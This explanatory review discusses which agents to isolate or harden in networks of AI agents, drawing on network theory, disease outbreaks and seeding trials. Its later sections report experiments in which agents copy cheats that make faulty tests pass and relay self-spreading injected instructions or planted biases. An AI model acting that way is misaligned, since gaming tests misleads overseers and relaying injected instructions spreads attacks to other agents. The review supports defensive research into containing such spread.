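Betweenness did worse than degree when it was calculated once, but much better when it was recalculated after every removal. The medians are not strictly comparable, because recalculated betweenness did not finish on any network with 100,000 nodes or more. On networks with fewer than 10,000 nodes, however, it had a better average rank than the method that led the benchmark overall, even with failed runs counted against it.

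Masuda found the same contrast. A single betweenness ranking did so poorly on all his networks that he left it out of his plots. Recalculated betweenness beat his own method on the generated networks with communities, but it was too slow for his real networks, the smallest of which had 10,680 nodes.

The time needed to rank agents by betweenness grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of links, and each recalculation takes about as long as the first ranking. Taking apart a whole sparse network with recalculation after each removal takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, so ten times as many nodes means a thousand times as much work. A small budget avoids most of this. For 1,000 agents with 5,000 links, one ranking takes on the order of 5 million steps and choosing ten agents takes about 50 million, which is little work for a modern computer. If only one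 agent will be isolated, no recalculation is needed.

Hub methods can also be improved. The CoreHD algorithm strips away the network's dead ends, removes the best-connected node from what is left, and repeats. At the end it puts back any nodes it did not need to remove. Yang and colleagues found that it removed a median of 10.7% of nodes and finished on every network, typically in less than two seconds. In these tests, updating the ranking mattered at least as much as the choice between degree and betweenness.

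The benchmark is a limited guide for agent systems because it leaves out networks whose links have directions, weights or timing, and it measures fragmentation instead of infections. Even the best methods must remove at least a tenth of the nodes to reach its target, while an operator may be able to isolate only a handful of agents.

### When one exposure is not enough

All these rankings assume that a single contact can be enough to pass something on. In a complex contagion, one contact usually isn't enough, so a bridge made of one link may carry nothing. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued in 2007 that such contagions need wide bridges, meaning several links between the same two neighbourhoods, so that someone on the far side hears from more than one adopter. Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025), in *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, add that betweenness is a poor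 guide for these contagions because it counts any chain of single links as a usable path.

Suppose each of the 23 agents adopts a forbidden shortcut once two of its contacts have adopted it, and two neighbouring ring agents start using it. Their hub now has two adopting contacts, so it adopts too. The next agents along the ring then have two adopting contacts, the hub and one neighbour, and the shortcut eventually spreads to all 11 agents in the group. X has only one contact in that group and never adopts, so isolating X in advance doesn't change the spread. If the operator isolates the group's hub instead, the next ring agents have only one adopting contact each, and no other agent adopts the shortcut.

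The result changes again if agents respond to the share of their contacts that have adopted. Suppose an agent adopts when at least half of its contacts have, and the two starting agents don't talk to X. The hub now needs five adopting contacts and has two, so the spread stops immediately. Isolating the hub makes things worse, because the ring agents lose a contact that had not adopted. Most of them are left with two contacts, so one adopter is enough to convert them. The shortcut then spreads around the ring and on to X, reaching 11 agents in all. This assumes that agents ignore contacts they can no longer hear from.

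| Agents adopt when | No action | X isolated | That group's hub isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact has adopted | 23 | 11 | 22 |
| Two contacts have adopted | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Half their contacts have adopted | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The network and the starting agents are the same in every row, so the operator needs to know the adoption curve as well as the map to decide which agent to isolate.

A wide bridge may work in only one direction, but some work in both. Suppose three direct links replace X. Agents P and Q are neighbours in the first group's ring, and R and S are neighbours in the second's. P links to both R and S, and Q links to R. With a threshold of two, once the whole first group has adopted, P and Q convert R, then P and R convert S, and the rest of the second group follows. The spread can also run the other way, because R and S convert P, and then P and R convert Q.

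If S is linked to T, a different agent in the first ring, instead of P, the first group can still convert the second. R adopts after exposure to P and Q, and S then adopts after exposure to R and T. But if the second group adopts first, P, Q and T have only one adopting contact each, so the behaviour doesn't spread to the first group. Tschofenig and Guilbeault found in simulations and proofs that such one-way routes are common, and become more common as the number of exposures required goes up. Before cutting a wide bridge, an operator should therefore check whether the behaviour can spread across it from the affected side.

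They also found that when adoption takes more exposures, contagions spread more often from the edge of a network to its best-connected nodes than the other way. A hub may then be a poor place for a contagion to start but still essential for passing it on, like the hub in the example with a threshold of two.

### Acting after the spread has begun

Most of these simulations immunise nodes before or at the moment the infection starts. An operator often detects an infection only after it has started spreading, and by then the best agents to isolate may have changed.

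Delay can change which agents the operator should isolate and how many. Suppose again that one exposure is enough and every contact transmits in one step. A hostile instruction starts with an agent on the far side of the first ring from X. It reaches the whole group in two steps, X in the third and X's contact in the second group in the fourth. Isolating X after two steps limits the spread to 11 agents. After four steps, isolating X no longer helps, but isolating its newly infected contact limits the total to 13. After five steps, the second hub and two more ring agents also have the instruction. Isolating only the hub would slow the spread, but the operator would have to isolate all three to save the remaining seven agents.

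Delay can have a more abrupt effect when infections depend on groups. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks*, simulated people who meet in pairs and threes, with new meetings at every step. In a meeting of three, a susceptible person can catch the infection only if both others have it. People who recover can catch it again, and immunisation happens at a chosen moment.

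With 33% of people immunised at random, the infection died out if few people had it at the time and persisted if many did. Delaying immunisation markedly raised the coverage needed to eliminate the infection, which stayed common just below that coverage and disappeared just above it. According to Han and colleagues, the outcome doesn't depend on the starting level in changing networks where people meet only in pairs. Meetings of three sustain the infection once it is common, but hardly matter when it is rare, because two infected people seldom meet the same susceptible person.

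The best people to immunise change for the same reason. Han and colleagues score each person by their contribution to new infections:

2β₁a₁ + 3β₂ρ(1 − ω)a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which the person starts meetings of two and of three, and β₁ and β₂ are the infection rates in those meetings. ρ is the share of people infected just before the intervention, and ω is the share immunised. With the paper's values of β₁ = 0.0034, β₂ = 0.06 and ω = 33%, starting meetings of two counts nearly six times as much as starting meetings of three when 1% of people are infected, but starting meetings of three counts about eleven times as much when 60% are infected.

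Immunising the people with the highest scores required the lowest coverage of all the methods tested, both early and late. The switch from pairs to threes also appeared in simulations based on records of real face-to-face contacts, and when the researchers chose targets from the recent contacts of randomly selected people. The model shows that a priority list drawn up before an outbreak can be wrong by the time anyone uses it, even if the agents' contact habits haven't changed. It has no communities, so it doesn't test whether targeting bridges becomes less effective with delay.

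## Field evidence from outbreaks and seeding trials

A real outbreak can't be rerun with hubs protected instead of bridges, as a simulation can, so researchers can only judge a choice of targets by estimating what would have happened otherwise. The evidence on seeding, or choosing who starts a spread, is stronger because researchers have randomised the choice of seeds across hundreds of villages.

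### Vaccinating wolves along their corridors

The closest field case to protecting bridges concerns Ethiopian wolves, which catch rabies from domestic dogs. Only about 500 of the wolves survive, more than half of them in the Bale Mountains, where packs defend separate territories. The packs cluster in a few areas with narrow valleys between them, so the areas resemble network communities and the packs in or near the valleys resemble bridges.

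*Rabies in Endangered Ethiopian Wolves* (Randall, Williams and colleagues, 2004) describes an outbreak that began in August 2003 in the Web Valley, home to about 95 wolves. Within six months, 74 of them had died or disappeared, compared with about 12 in a normal half-year. A laboratory confirmed rabies on 28 October, and vaccination began in mid-November. Teams trapped and injected 69 wolves in two neighbouring areas, Sanetti and Morebawa, starting with packs next to the affected ones, but did not vaccinate in the Web Valley itself. According to the University of Oxford's *A novel vaccination strategy to safeguard the Ethiopian wolf from extinction*, the vaccinations covered just under 40% of the surviving wolves in neighbouring packs.

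The heavy losses stayed in the Web Valley, although searchers also found two carcasses in Morebawa and one in another valley. All but two of the vaccinated wolves were alive two months after vaccination. Knobel, Fooks and colleagues (2008) date the last confirmed rabies death to two months after vaccination began (*Trapping and vaccination of endangered Ethiopian wolves to control an outbreak*).

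These observations don't establish that the vaccine contained the outbreak. Of the 38 carcasses found in the Web Valley, 28 were found before vaccination started, so the outbreak may already have been running out of wolves to infect. There was also no comparable set of unvaccinated areas. The closest comparison is the early 1990s, when nobody vaccinated the wolves and the Bale population fell from about 450 to between 120 and 160, with severe losses in both the Web Valley and Sanetti.

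The estimate of the vaccine's effect comes from a model that Dan Haydon's team published in 2006. *Saving the Ethiopian wolf* (Stafford, 2006) reports that vaccination in the model reduced the chance of infection passing through a corridor from about 25% to 8%. If those figures are right, a corridor had a 75% chance of staying clear without the vaccine and 92% with it. A clear corridor is therefore only slightly more likely with vaccination than without, so the real outcome is weak evidence about which model of the outbreak is correct.

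The same modelling produced a plan for later outbreaks, described in *Vaccine could help save endangered Ethiopian wolves* (2006). Once monitors find two rabid carcasses, teams should vaccinate the wolves in the connecting valleys, which are bridges outside the outbreak. According to the University of Oxford, this would leave enough time even if monitors found only 20% of carcasses. The plan also covers the affected packs, where vaccinating 10–40% of the wolves could substantially reduce deaths if teams chose the large, highly connected packs, which are something like hubs.

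It also suits a small budget, because it aims to prevent the largest outbreaks instead of eliminating rabies. The 2003 campaign cost about £30,000. Claudio Sillero, one of Haydon's co-authors, told Stafford that vaccinating all the domestic dogs in Ethiopia would cost several million.

Conservationists used the strategy again in 2008, when they vaccinated 98 wolves and the outbreak stayed in its original area. In a later outbreak, according to the Ethiopian Wolf Conservation Programme, teams vaccinated packs on the routes to other areas and recorded no further deaths, though some may have gone unnoticed. These cases add some support, but they too lack a comparison.

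In 2019 disease did get through. Marino, Preston and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Rabies and Canine Distemper Outbreaks and Infection in Endangered Ethiopian Wolves*, traced its spread along the corridor from the Web Valley to Morebawa, where ten packs had recently received oral rabies vaccine. This time two diseases were circulating, and tests confirmed distemper, which a rabies vaccine does not prevent, in at least one death near the end of the outbreak. Protecting a bridge against one known threat leaves it open to others, whereas closing the route would stop them all. Similarly, a filter for one hostile instruction leaves a bridging agent open to others.

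### The Wuhan travel ban

On 23 January 2020, Chinese authorities stopped travel out of Wuhan, a city of 11 million and the largest transport hub in central China. In *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) simulated the epidemic with and without the ban. Their model used travel data to connect more than 3,200 local populations, most of them centred on airports.

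Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that the January 2020 travel ban in Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days. The ban had a larger effect outside China, where it reduced the number of cases arriving from the mainland by 77% in early February. But the paper's model projected that imported cases would increase again after two to three weeks.

The Wuhan travel ban came after the virus had spread beyond the city. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that on 22 January there were about 118,000 infections in Wuhan and 7,500 elsewhere in mainland China. Tian and colleagues, in *An investigation of transmission control measures during the first 50 days of the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, also concluded that the restrictions were too late to keep the virus from reaching 262 cities within 28 days. Before the ban, Wuhan was the source of about 86% of the cases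 exported abroad. Afterwards the leading sources were Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. Closing Wuhan late therefore left the next most important cities with a larger share of the exported cases. The best agent to isolate can likewise change while an instruction spreads.

Another estimate of the ban's effect is roughly consistent with the previous one, though it sounds much larger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, calculated that there would have been 118% more cases over the following week without the ban. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that infections were doubling every 4.2 days, and at that rate an increase of 118% takes 4.7 days.

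Early restrictions seem to have helped more than later ones. The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters of COVID-19* cites a finding that cities which imposed restrictions before detecting their first case later had fewer cases than cities which waited. Cities that acted early may also have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

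### Why a partial cut mostly buys time

While an outbreak grows, so does the number of infections it sends elsewhere. If cases grow at a rate r, exports at time t are proportional to eʳᵗ. Removing a share c of the crossings multiplies them by 1 − c, which has the same effect as moving the whole curve later by a delay d:

(1 − c) × exp(rt) = exp(r(t − d)), where d = ln(1/(1 − c)) / r

The first export therefore comes about d later. Because the doubling time is ln 2 / r, this delay is log₂(1/(1 − c)) doubling times, whatever the growth rate. A 90% cut delays the first export by 3.3 doubling times, which is ten days if cases double every three days but 33 minutes if they double every ten minutes.

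| Crossings cut | Doubling times gained | If cases double every 3 days | If cases double every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 days | 33 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 | 20 days | 66 minutes |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 30 days | 100 minutes |

With the 4.2-day doubling time for COVID-19, a 90% cut in travel would delay the epidemic by 14 days. In simulations by Chinazzi and colleagues, cutting travel to and from mainland China by 90% delayed the epidemic there by no more than two weeks. *Lessons from past pandemics*, another review, describes a similar result from a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in Hong Kong. Cutting air travel from infected regions by 99% delayed the peak by up to two weeks, and neither a 90% nor a 99% cut reduced the size of the epidemic by more than 10%.

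Slowing the spread inside each community works differently, because it lowers r and the benefit compounds. Chinazzi and colleagues projected how many cases from mainland China other countries would detect each day by 1 March:

| Travel reduction | Transmission unchanged | Transmission 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 | 26 |
| 90% | 35 | 5 |

A 40% travel reduction combined with a modest fall in transmission worked better than a 90% travel reduction alone. This is a reason for operators to pair any cut between groups with a measure that makes agents inside each group less likely to comply.

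A partial cut can prevent spread, not just delay it, if the local outbreak ends by itself, because the total number of crossings is then limited. If a local outbreak would cause an average of N independent crossings, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − exp(−N). The 25% and 8% chances of spread in the wolf model correspond to averages of 0.29 and 0.083 crossings, so vaccination removed about 71% of them. In an outbreak that kept growing, a cut of that size would delay spread by fewer than two doubling times. For the wolves, it permanently prevented about two thirds of the expected spreads, because rabies killed its hosts in the Web Valley and then died out there. A cut can keep the community-level reproduction number below 1 when local outbreaks end this way.

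Before cutting links between groups, an operator needs to know whether an outbreak inside a group will die out on its own. If it won't, the cut mainly gives the operator time to find and correct affected agents. A delay of 33 minutes may be long enough for an automated check but is short for a human investigation.

### Randomised seeding trials

The Malawi trial of pit planting is one of the clearest tests of whether network position matters for planting something useful. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, mapped social ties in 200 villages and had government advisers train two farmers in each. They assigned 50 villages at random to each of four ways of choosing the pair:

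- In the comparison group, the advisers chose as they normally would.
- In the "complex contagion" group, a simulation in which farmers needed to know two informed people chose the pair. Both were usually central.
- In the "simple contagion" group, one informed contact was enough in the simulation. It usually chose one central farmer and one nearer the edge of the network.
- In the "geo" group, the researchers used the distance between homes as a stand-in for social ties. The pair usually had contacts near each other but were not central.

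Over three years, adoption in villages with two central seeds rose from zero to about 11%. Adoption in the comparison villages was three percentage points lower in both the second and third years, but only the second-year difference was statistically significant. The groups differed more clearly in whether the technique spread at all. In 45% of the comparison villages, nobody except the trained farmers had adopted it after three years. Villages with two central seeds were 56% more likely to have at least one adopter besides the trained farmers.

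Beaman and colleagues think many farmers needed to hear from more than one person. They found that farmers with ties to two trained farmers were more likely to learn about the technique and adopt it than similarly placed farmers with ties to one. They concede that other explanations for the advantage of two central seeds are hard to rule out.

Mapping a network is expensive, so Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, tested whether villagers could identify good seeds themselves. They told three to five households in each of 213 Indian villages about a free phone number. Every caller would win a mobile phone or some cash, and extra callers did not reduce anyone's chances. In a third of the villages, the seeds were people others had named as good at spreading information. In another third they were respected elders, and in the rest the researchers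 picked them at random.

Villages seeded with people nominated as good at passing on news made an average of 11.7 calls, compared with 8.1 for villages with random seeds and 6.9 for villages seeded with elders, who were chosen for their social status. The average with nominees was 44% higher than with random seeds, even though villagers had also nominated some of the random seeds. The 2019 version by Banerjee and colleagues adds a trial in 521 villages in Haryana, where information about monthly immunisation camps also spread significantly further from nominees than from random seeds.

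Banerjee and colleagues suggest that villagers can identify central people by noticing whose news they hear most often. They measure a person's position by "diffusion centrality", the expected number of times that others hear a message which starts with that person:

D(i) = q w₁(i) + q² w₂(i) + … + qᵀ w_T(i)

Here q is the chance that a message crosses a link in one round, T is the number of rounds, and wₜ(i) counts the routes of t steps that start at i, including routes that double back. With one round, the score ranks people by degree. In the 23-agent network, with two rounds and a q of 0.5, a hub scores 12.75, most ring agents score 5.5, and X scores 3, the lowest of all 23 agents, although it has the highest betweenness. The best agent to isolate can therefore be the worst one to start a message from when the message has only a short time to spread.

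In the villages, nominees still had most of their advantage after Banerjee and colleagues accounted for diffusion centrality, so position did not fully explain it. The nominees may have been more talkative or more trusted, or the measured network may have missed some ties.

Researchers have also chosen seeds the way people are chosen for vaccination in acquaintance immunisation. Beaman and colleagues cite a 2015 study of health behaviours in Honduras as one of the studies that found faster diffusion from well-placed seeds.

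None of these trials compared bridges with hubs for disease control. They measured farming, phone calls and the spread of health information, and none had a group of villages where the seeds were people who linked communities. They provide evidence that well-placed seeds can spread something further, but that does not establish whom to isolate.

### The case for a few more random seeds

Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, question whether finding well-placed seeds is worth the trouble. They studied a standard model in which each newly informed person has one chance to inform each contact. For a broad range of random networks, they found that either a slightly larger set of random seeds spreads the message further than the best possible set, or even the best set doesn't spread it far. Simulations on real networks supported this. *Are Influencers Overrated?*, Stanford's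 summary of an earlier draft, gives an example in which seven random seeds reach roughly as many people as five optimal ones.

Careful targeting can add little when there are several random seeds, because a message needs only one way into the well-connected centre of a network. Suppose each random seed has a 40% chance of starting a large spread. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92% with five seeds and 97% with seven, so targeting could raise it only slightly. Targeting also adds little if transmission is so unlikely that large spreads never start.

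Beaman and colleagues list three conditions for the argument: one exposure is enough for adoption, people interact frequently, and the spread has plenty of time. The first condition probably did not hold in Malawi. Random seeds often land near the centre of a network but seldom share contacts, so few people hear from two of them. The phone trial in India seems closer to the model, since hearing about the offer once could be enough to prompt a call. But its results don't contradict Akbarpour and colleagues, because it gave every group of villages three to five seeds and did not test whether extra random seeds would close the gap.

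The argument also doesn't carry over from seeding to isolation. One lucky removal seldom stops a spread, even though one lucky seed can start it, because the infection can usually take another route. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, breaking up a network meant removing far more of it when the removals were random than when they were well chosen. Where one exposure is enough to infect an agent, an attacker who can compromise a few extra agents may therefore gain little from a map of the network, but the operator trying to contain the attack still needs one.

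## Experiments on how AI agents influence one another

In the 23-agent network, the best agent to isolate depended on the adoption curve. Experiments on AI agents have found curves that differ from one another. Researchers can measure these curves much more directly for AI agents than for people, because they can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and change only the number of neighbours that have adopted.

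### Claims that need several endorsements

In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) gave agents yes-or-no opinions on topics such as green energy and told them what share of their peers disagreed. As that share rose, the rate at which agents changed their answer followed an S-shaped curve, with few changing at low levels of disagreement and then most changing within a narrow range. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, kept its answer until more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while ChatGPT-4o-mini, also old, changed its answer when only a minority did.

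Tathagata Banerjee and Nima Moghaddas measured the curve in more detail in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told an agent that k of its 10 peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked it to reply "adopt" or "decline". They then calculated the probability of adoption from the scores the model gave to the two replies:

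p(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_D − ℓ_A))

Here ℓ_A is the score for "adopt" and ℓ_D the score for "decline", so equal scores mean a probability of 50%. The threshold is the number of peers at which p(k) passes 50%.

These curves were S-shaped too, and the threshold depended on the claim, who endorsed it and the personality assigned to the agent. Mistral 7B, one of the two models, needed 2.1 peers to accept a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C. The other, Qwen2.5 3B, needed three endorsements from professional meteorologists to accept a plausible forecast, but 9.4 from people known for spreading rumours. Qwen agents described as credulous accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, while those described as sceptical never accepted any claim.

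The standard personality partly explains the shape of the curve, because its instructions said that the agent tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. This is close to a description of complex contagion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found S-shaped curves without that instruction, although they did ask agents to take their peers' answers into account. Every agent in the later study had ten peers, so the study also can't show whether agents respond to the number of peers who accept a claim or to the share who do.

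Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on a network, gave each about six neighbours, and made 12% of them believers at the start. In one version the agents formed a ring in which most of an agent's neighbours were linked to each other, and in the other the links were random. They chose a borderline forecast of 36°C, where the layout was most likely to matter, and ran each version 100 times.

| Model and claim | Believers at the end, clustered | Believers at the end, random |
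|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

Complex contagions should spread better on clustered networks, because an agent there is more likely to hear from several adopters at once. The result supports the theory that such contagions need wide bridges. But the experiment used small models, small networks and claims that no agent could check. The ring also had no separate communities, so the experiment didn't measure how much spreads across a bridge.

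The same study found that a consensus was harder to remove than to create. The researchers added agents that never gave up the claim, raised their share in steps to 40% and then lowered it to zero. Once the whole population believed the claim, the remaining agents kept believing it even after the last permanent believer was gone. The difference between belief levels as the share rose and as it fell was largest for the least plausible claim, which was hard to establish but just as hard to dislodge. Isolating the source after the whole population has accepted a claim would therefore not undo the belief.

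### Cheats that need one example

Vaid found a very different curve for copied cheating. In one of his 17 experiments, agents facing a faulty test could look at a record of their teammates' work, which contained zero to three cheats labelled as accepted. The last column gives the share that three cheats would have produced if each had been a separate chance to persuade the agent, as in a simple contagion.

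| OpenAI model | No cheats | One | Three | Three, if simple contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | over 99% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

Most of the effect came from a single example of cheating. With gpt-5.6-terra, about half of the agents that would otherwise have followed the rule cheated after seeing one example, but only about a quarter of those still following it cheated after seeing two more. In a complex contagion, later examples should matter more than the first. Here they mattered less, perhaps because some of the programming problems made cheating difficult however many examples an agent saw.

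Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label works like permission and because the code shows how to pass a test that honest code always fails. The second reason would explain why agents copied cheats that they knew had been rejected.

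His experiment with networks of 256 agents is harder to interpret. Besides the planted cheater, each of the 12 networks had 64 planted honest agents, and none of the work was labelled. On the problem where cheating spread and the honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% cheated three rounds later. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

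Much of this cheating can't have started with the planted agent. Only about six agents, or 3% of those not planted, could see its code in the first round, so most of the initial 11% must have cheated without seeing another agent's cheat. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Isolating the planted cheater, or any bridge near it, would not have stopped these agents.

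Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, whereas Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite pattern for beliefs. A simple contagion would also spread more in the random networks, because random links reach new parts of a network faster. However, Vaid warns that the design had little power to detect the difference, and the reported numbers of agents suggest that there were only two networks of each kind. The difference is therefore much weaker evidence for simple contagion than the effect of a single example.

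### Why both results can be right

How an agent responds to its contacts can depend on what is spreading, even when the model and the instructions stay the same. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents running Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it too. When one of three contacts had shared a post on gun rights, an agent shared it with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, two on migration and one on police funding, the probability was at most 0.23.

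That difference decided the outcome on a network of 1,000 agents with two contacts each on average. When about 1.6% of agents started the gun-rights post, its reach jumped to 73% of agents. The reach of the other posts grew gradually with the number of agents that started them. A bridge such as X hears from only one agent on the affected side, so it might pass on one post and block another, even though its position in the network is the same for both.

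Whether an agent shared a post depended on both the number and the share of its contacts that had already shared it. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about six or seven had done so, and an agent with 152 contacts needed roughly 12 to 18. Hubs therefore needed more contacts to share first, but a smaller share of their total. An adoption curve measured on agents with ten peers, like the one for temperature claims, may not apply to a hub.

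Models also differ in how they respond to the same examples. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents that often cheated on programming tests, then gave 14 models 3, 5 or 10 pieces of those agents' code as references for new tasks. The table shows how often four of these models cheated. The last column extrapolates from the result for three examples, assuming each example has a separate chance of leading the model to cheat.

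| Model | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 10, if simple contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Qwen3-235B responded more strongly as examples accumulated, which is a sign of reinforcement. Copying by Claude Opus 4.7 was close to a simple contagion, Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost reached its maximum rate of copying after three examples, and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all. These results are for a cheat that looked like ordinary test files. When the cheat was more conspicuous, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in only 19% of cases after ten examples.

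A model's developer is a poor guide to whether the model will resist other agents' influence. The Claude model Vaid tested never cheated and the OpenAI models often did, while Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with other versions and different cheats. Operators would have to test the models they use on the kind of behaviour they are worried about.

One exposure can be enough in some cases, while others can take several. An agent gets all of a piece of working code the first time it sees it, so a second copy adds little. A peer's belief in an odd weather forecast is weak evidence, so each further endorsement adds something. Labels can change whether one exposure is enough, since marking a single example "accepted" makes it more persuasive, and a claim from a good source needs fewer endorsements. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has varied content, labels and model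 together.

Isolating bridges is more promising against a usable shortcut or a convincing instruction than against a doubtful claim, unless several links join the groups.

### Infection hop by hop

A bridge is only worth isolating if what spreads survives being passed on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas and instructions survive this when they include a request to spread them further. An infected agent and a clean one could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased both agents' memory of the conversation, leaving only their files, and paired the newly infected agents with clean ones.

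The rate at which the instructions spread fell slightly at the second hop, then stayed nearly constant. The agent that the researchers infected directly passed the instructions on in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the instructions in the file that set their own goals and character, and in 17% if they had saved them elsewhere. When agents that had saved them elsewhere failed to pass them on, it was usually because they didn't try. Since 88% of infected agents had used the goals and character file, the average rate was about 50%, so an agent that meets more than two clean agents would, on average, infect more than one of them.

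These rates are for a deliberate attack, in which an automated search had selected the instructions for how well they spread. Some models still resisted completely. When the instructions were already in its own goal file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread them, deleted them and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, so more capable models were not always more resistant. When agents could infect one another only through posts on a simulated social network, the researchers found nothing that spread past the first agent without help from conventional malware.

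Agents also change what they pass on. Ideas that agents retold in their own words often kept spreading for ten hops but lost most of their original content, while word-for-word copies stayed largely intact. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden bias planted in one of six agents weakened as it spread but did not disappear.

Cheating can persist, and even become more common, as agents pass code to one another. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of clean agents after the original cheater had left. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the conspicuous cheat became more common with each hop, as justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive.

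### The nearest test of a bridge

Papadopoulos and colleagues also studied a team of six agents working on a shared coding project, one of them infected from the start. In one layout, the infected agent could message all the others. In another, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. They counted an agent as infected if its final notes clearly promoted the planted idea.

Adoption was low for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in the layout with an intermediary. The idea often failed to spread at the second hop, though in some trials the intermediary passed it on. An agent with no special protection can therefore block much of what reaches it.

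The comparison doesn't show that bridges are better targets than hubs. The intermediary could message all five other agents, so it was a hub as well as a bridge. The researchers didn't remove or protect it, or compare it with another target. They had also developed the ideas in the layout where the infected agent could reach every other agent, so those ideas may have been good at persuading an agent directly but poor at getting it to persuade others. Ideas developed to spread through an intermediary might have succeeded more often.

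Experiments on teams with a central supervisor gave similar results. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single false statement in two such systems. When it started with the supervisor, infection reached 100% in both. When it started with a worker, infection reached only 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other, because the supervisor, again both the hub and the relay, had to adopt the error before it could reach the other workers.

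Xie and colleagues fitted a simple-contagion model to the spread of errors, in which the chance that an agent newly adopts an error in a given round is

1 − Π (1 − β sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the probability that contact j already holds the error, β is the chance that one contact passes it on, and the product runs over all the contacts the agent listens to. The model followed the observed averages closely. But they compared it only with another version of simple contagion, and in teams with a supervisor or a single chain of command, most agents listen to just one other agent. Such data can't show whether a second exposure would have had an extra effect.

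### Warnings as immunisation

Papadopoulos and colleagues protected agents by adding a short paragraph to the agents' standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agents not to comply with them. None of the researchers' self-spreading instructions spread among the warned agents. The researchers then ran 15 more rounds of automated search for versions that would spread among warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. They tested over 150 new versions, and none got beyond one hop. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to remove the instructions and become wary themselves, so the protection could also spread.

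The warning worked well partly because it described the request to pass the contagion on, which these contagions need in order to spread and which is hard to hide. Agents can copy a cheat without any such request, and in Vaid's experiments, most agents in several models copied one despite a rule against cheating.

More specific warnings did reduce cheating, especially before the system had accepted the cheat. When a record without labels contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message from an honest agent, naming the faulty test and the rule, cut that to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. In a separate experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record said the cheat had been accepted. In the large networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with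 30% without warnings.

Where agents saw the warning also mattered. A note in the shared record, just above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference, since 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note. An operator who wants to immunise a bridge should therefore put the warning in its instructions or send it as a message before anyone approves the bad example.

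A warning can also be too broad. The sceptical agents in Banerjee and Moghaddas's study were immune to implausible forecasts, but they also rejected plausible ones. A bridge agent that rejects every message is no more useful to the groups it connects than one the operator has removed.

### Hardening a bridge instead of removing it

Because agents can refuse or alter what they relay, an operator could try to keep a bridge from spreading a threat without isolating it. The operator could run the bridge on a model that has resisted that particular threat in tests, warn the bridge agent, or have it check messages before forwarding them. The groups it connects could then keep exchanging useful work.

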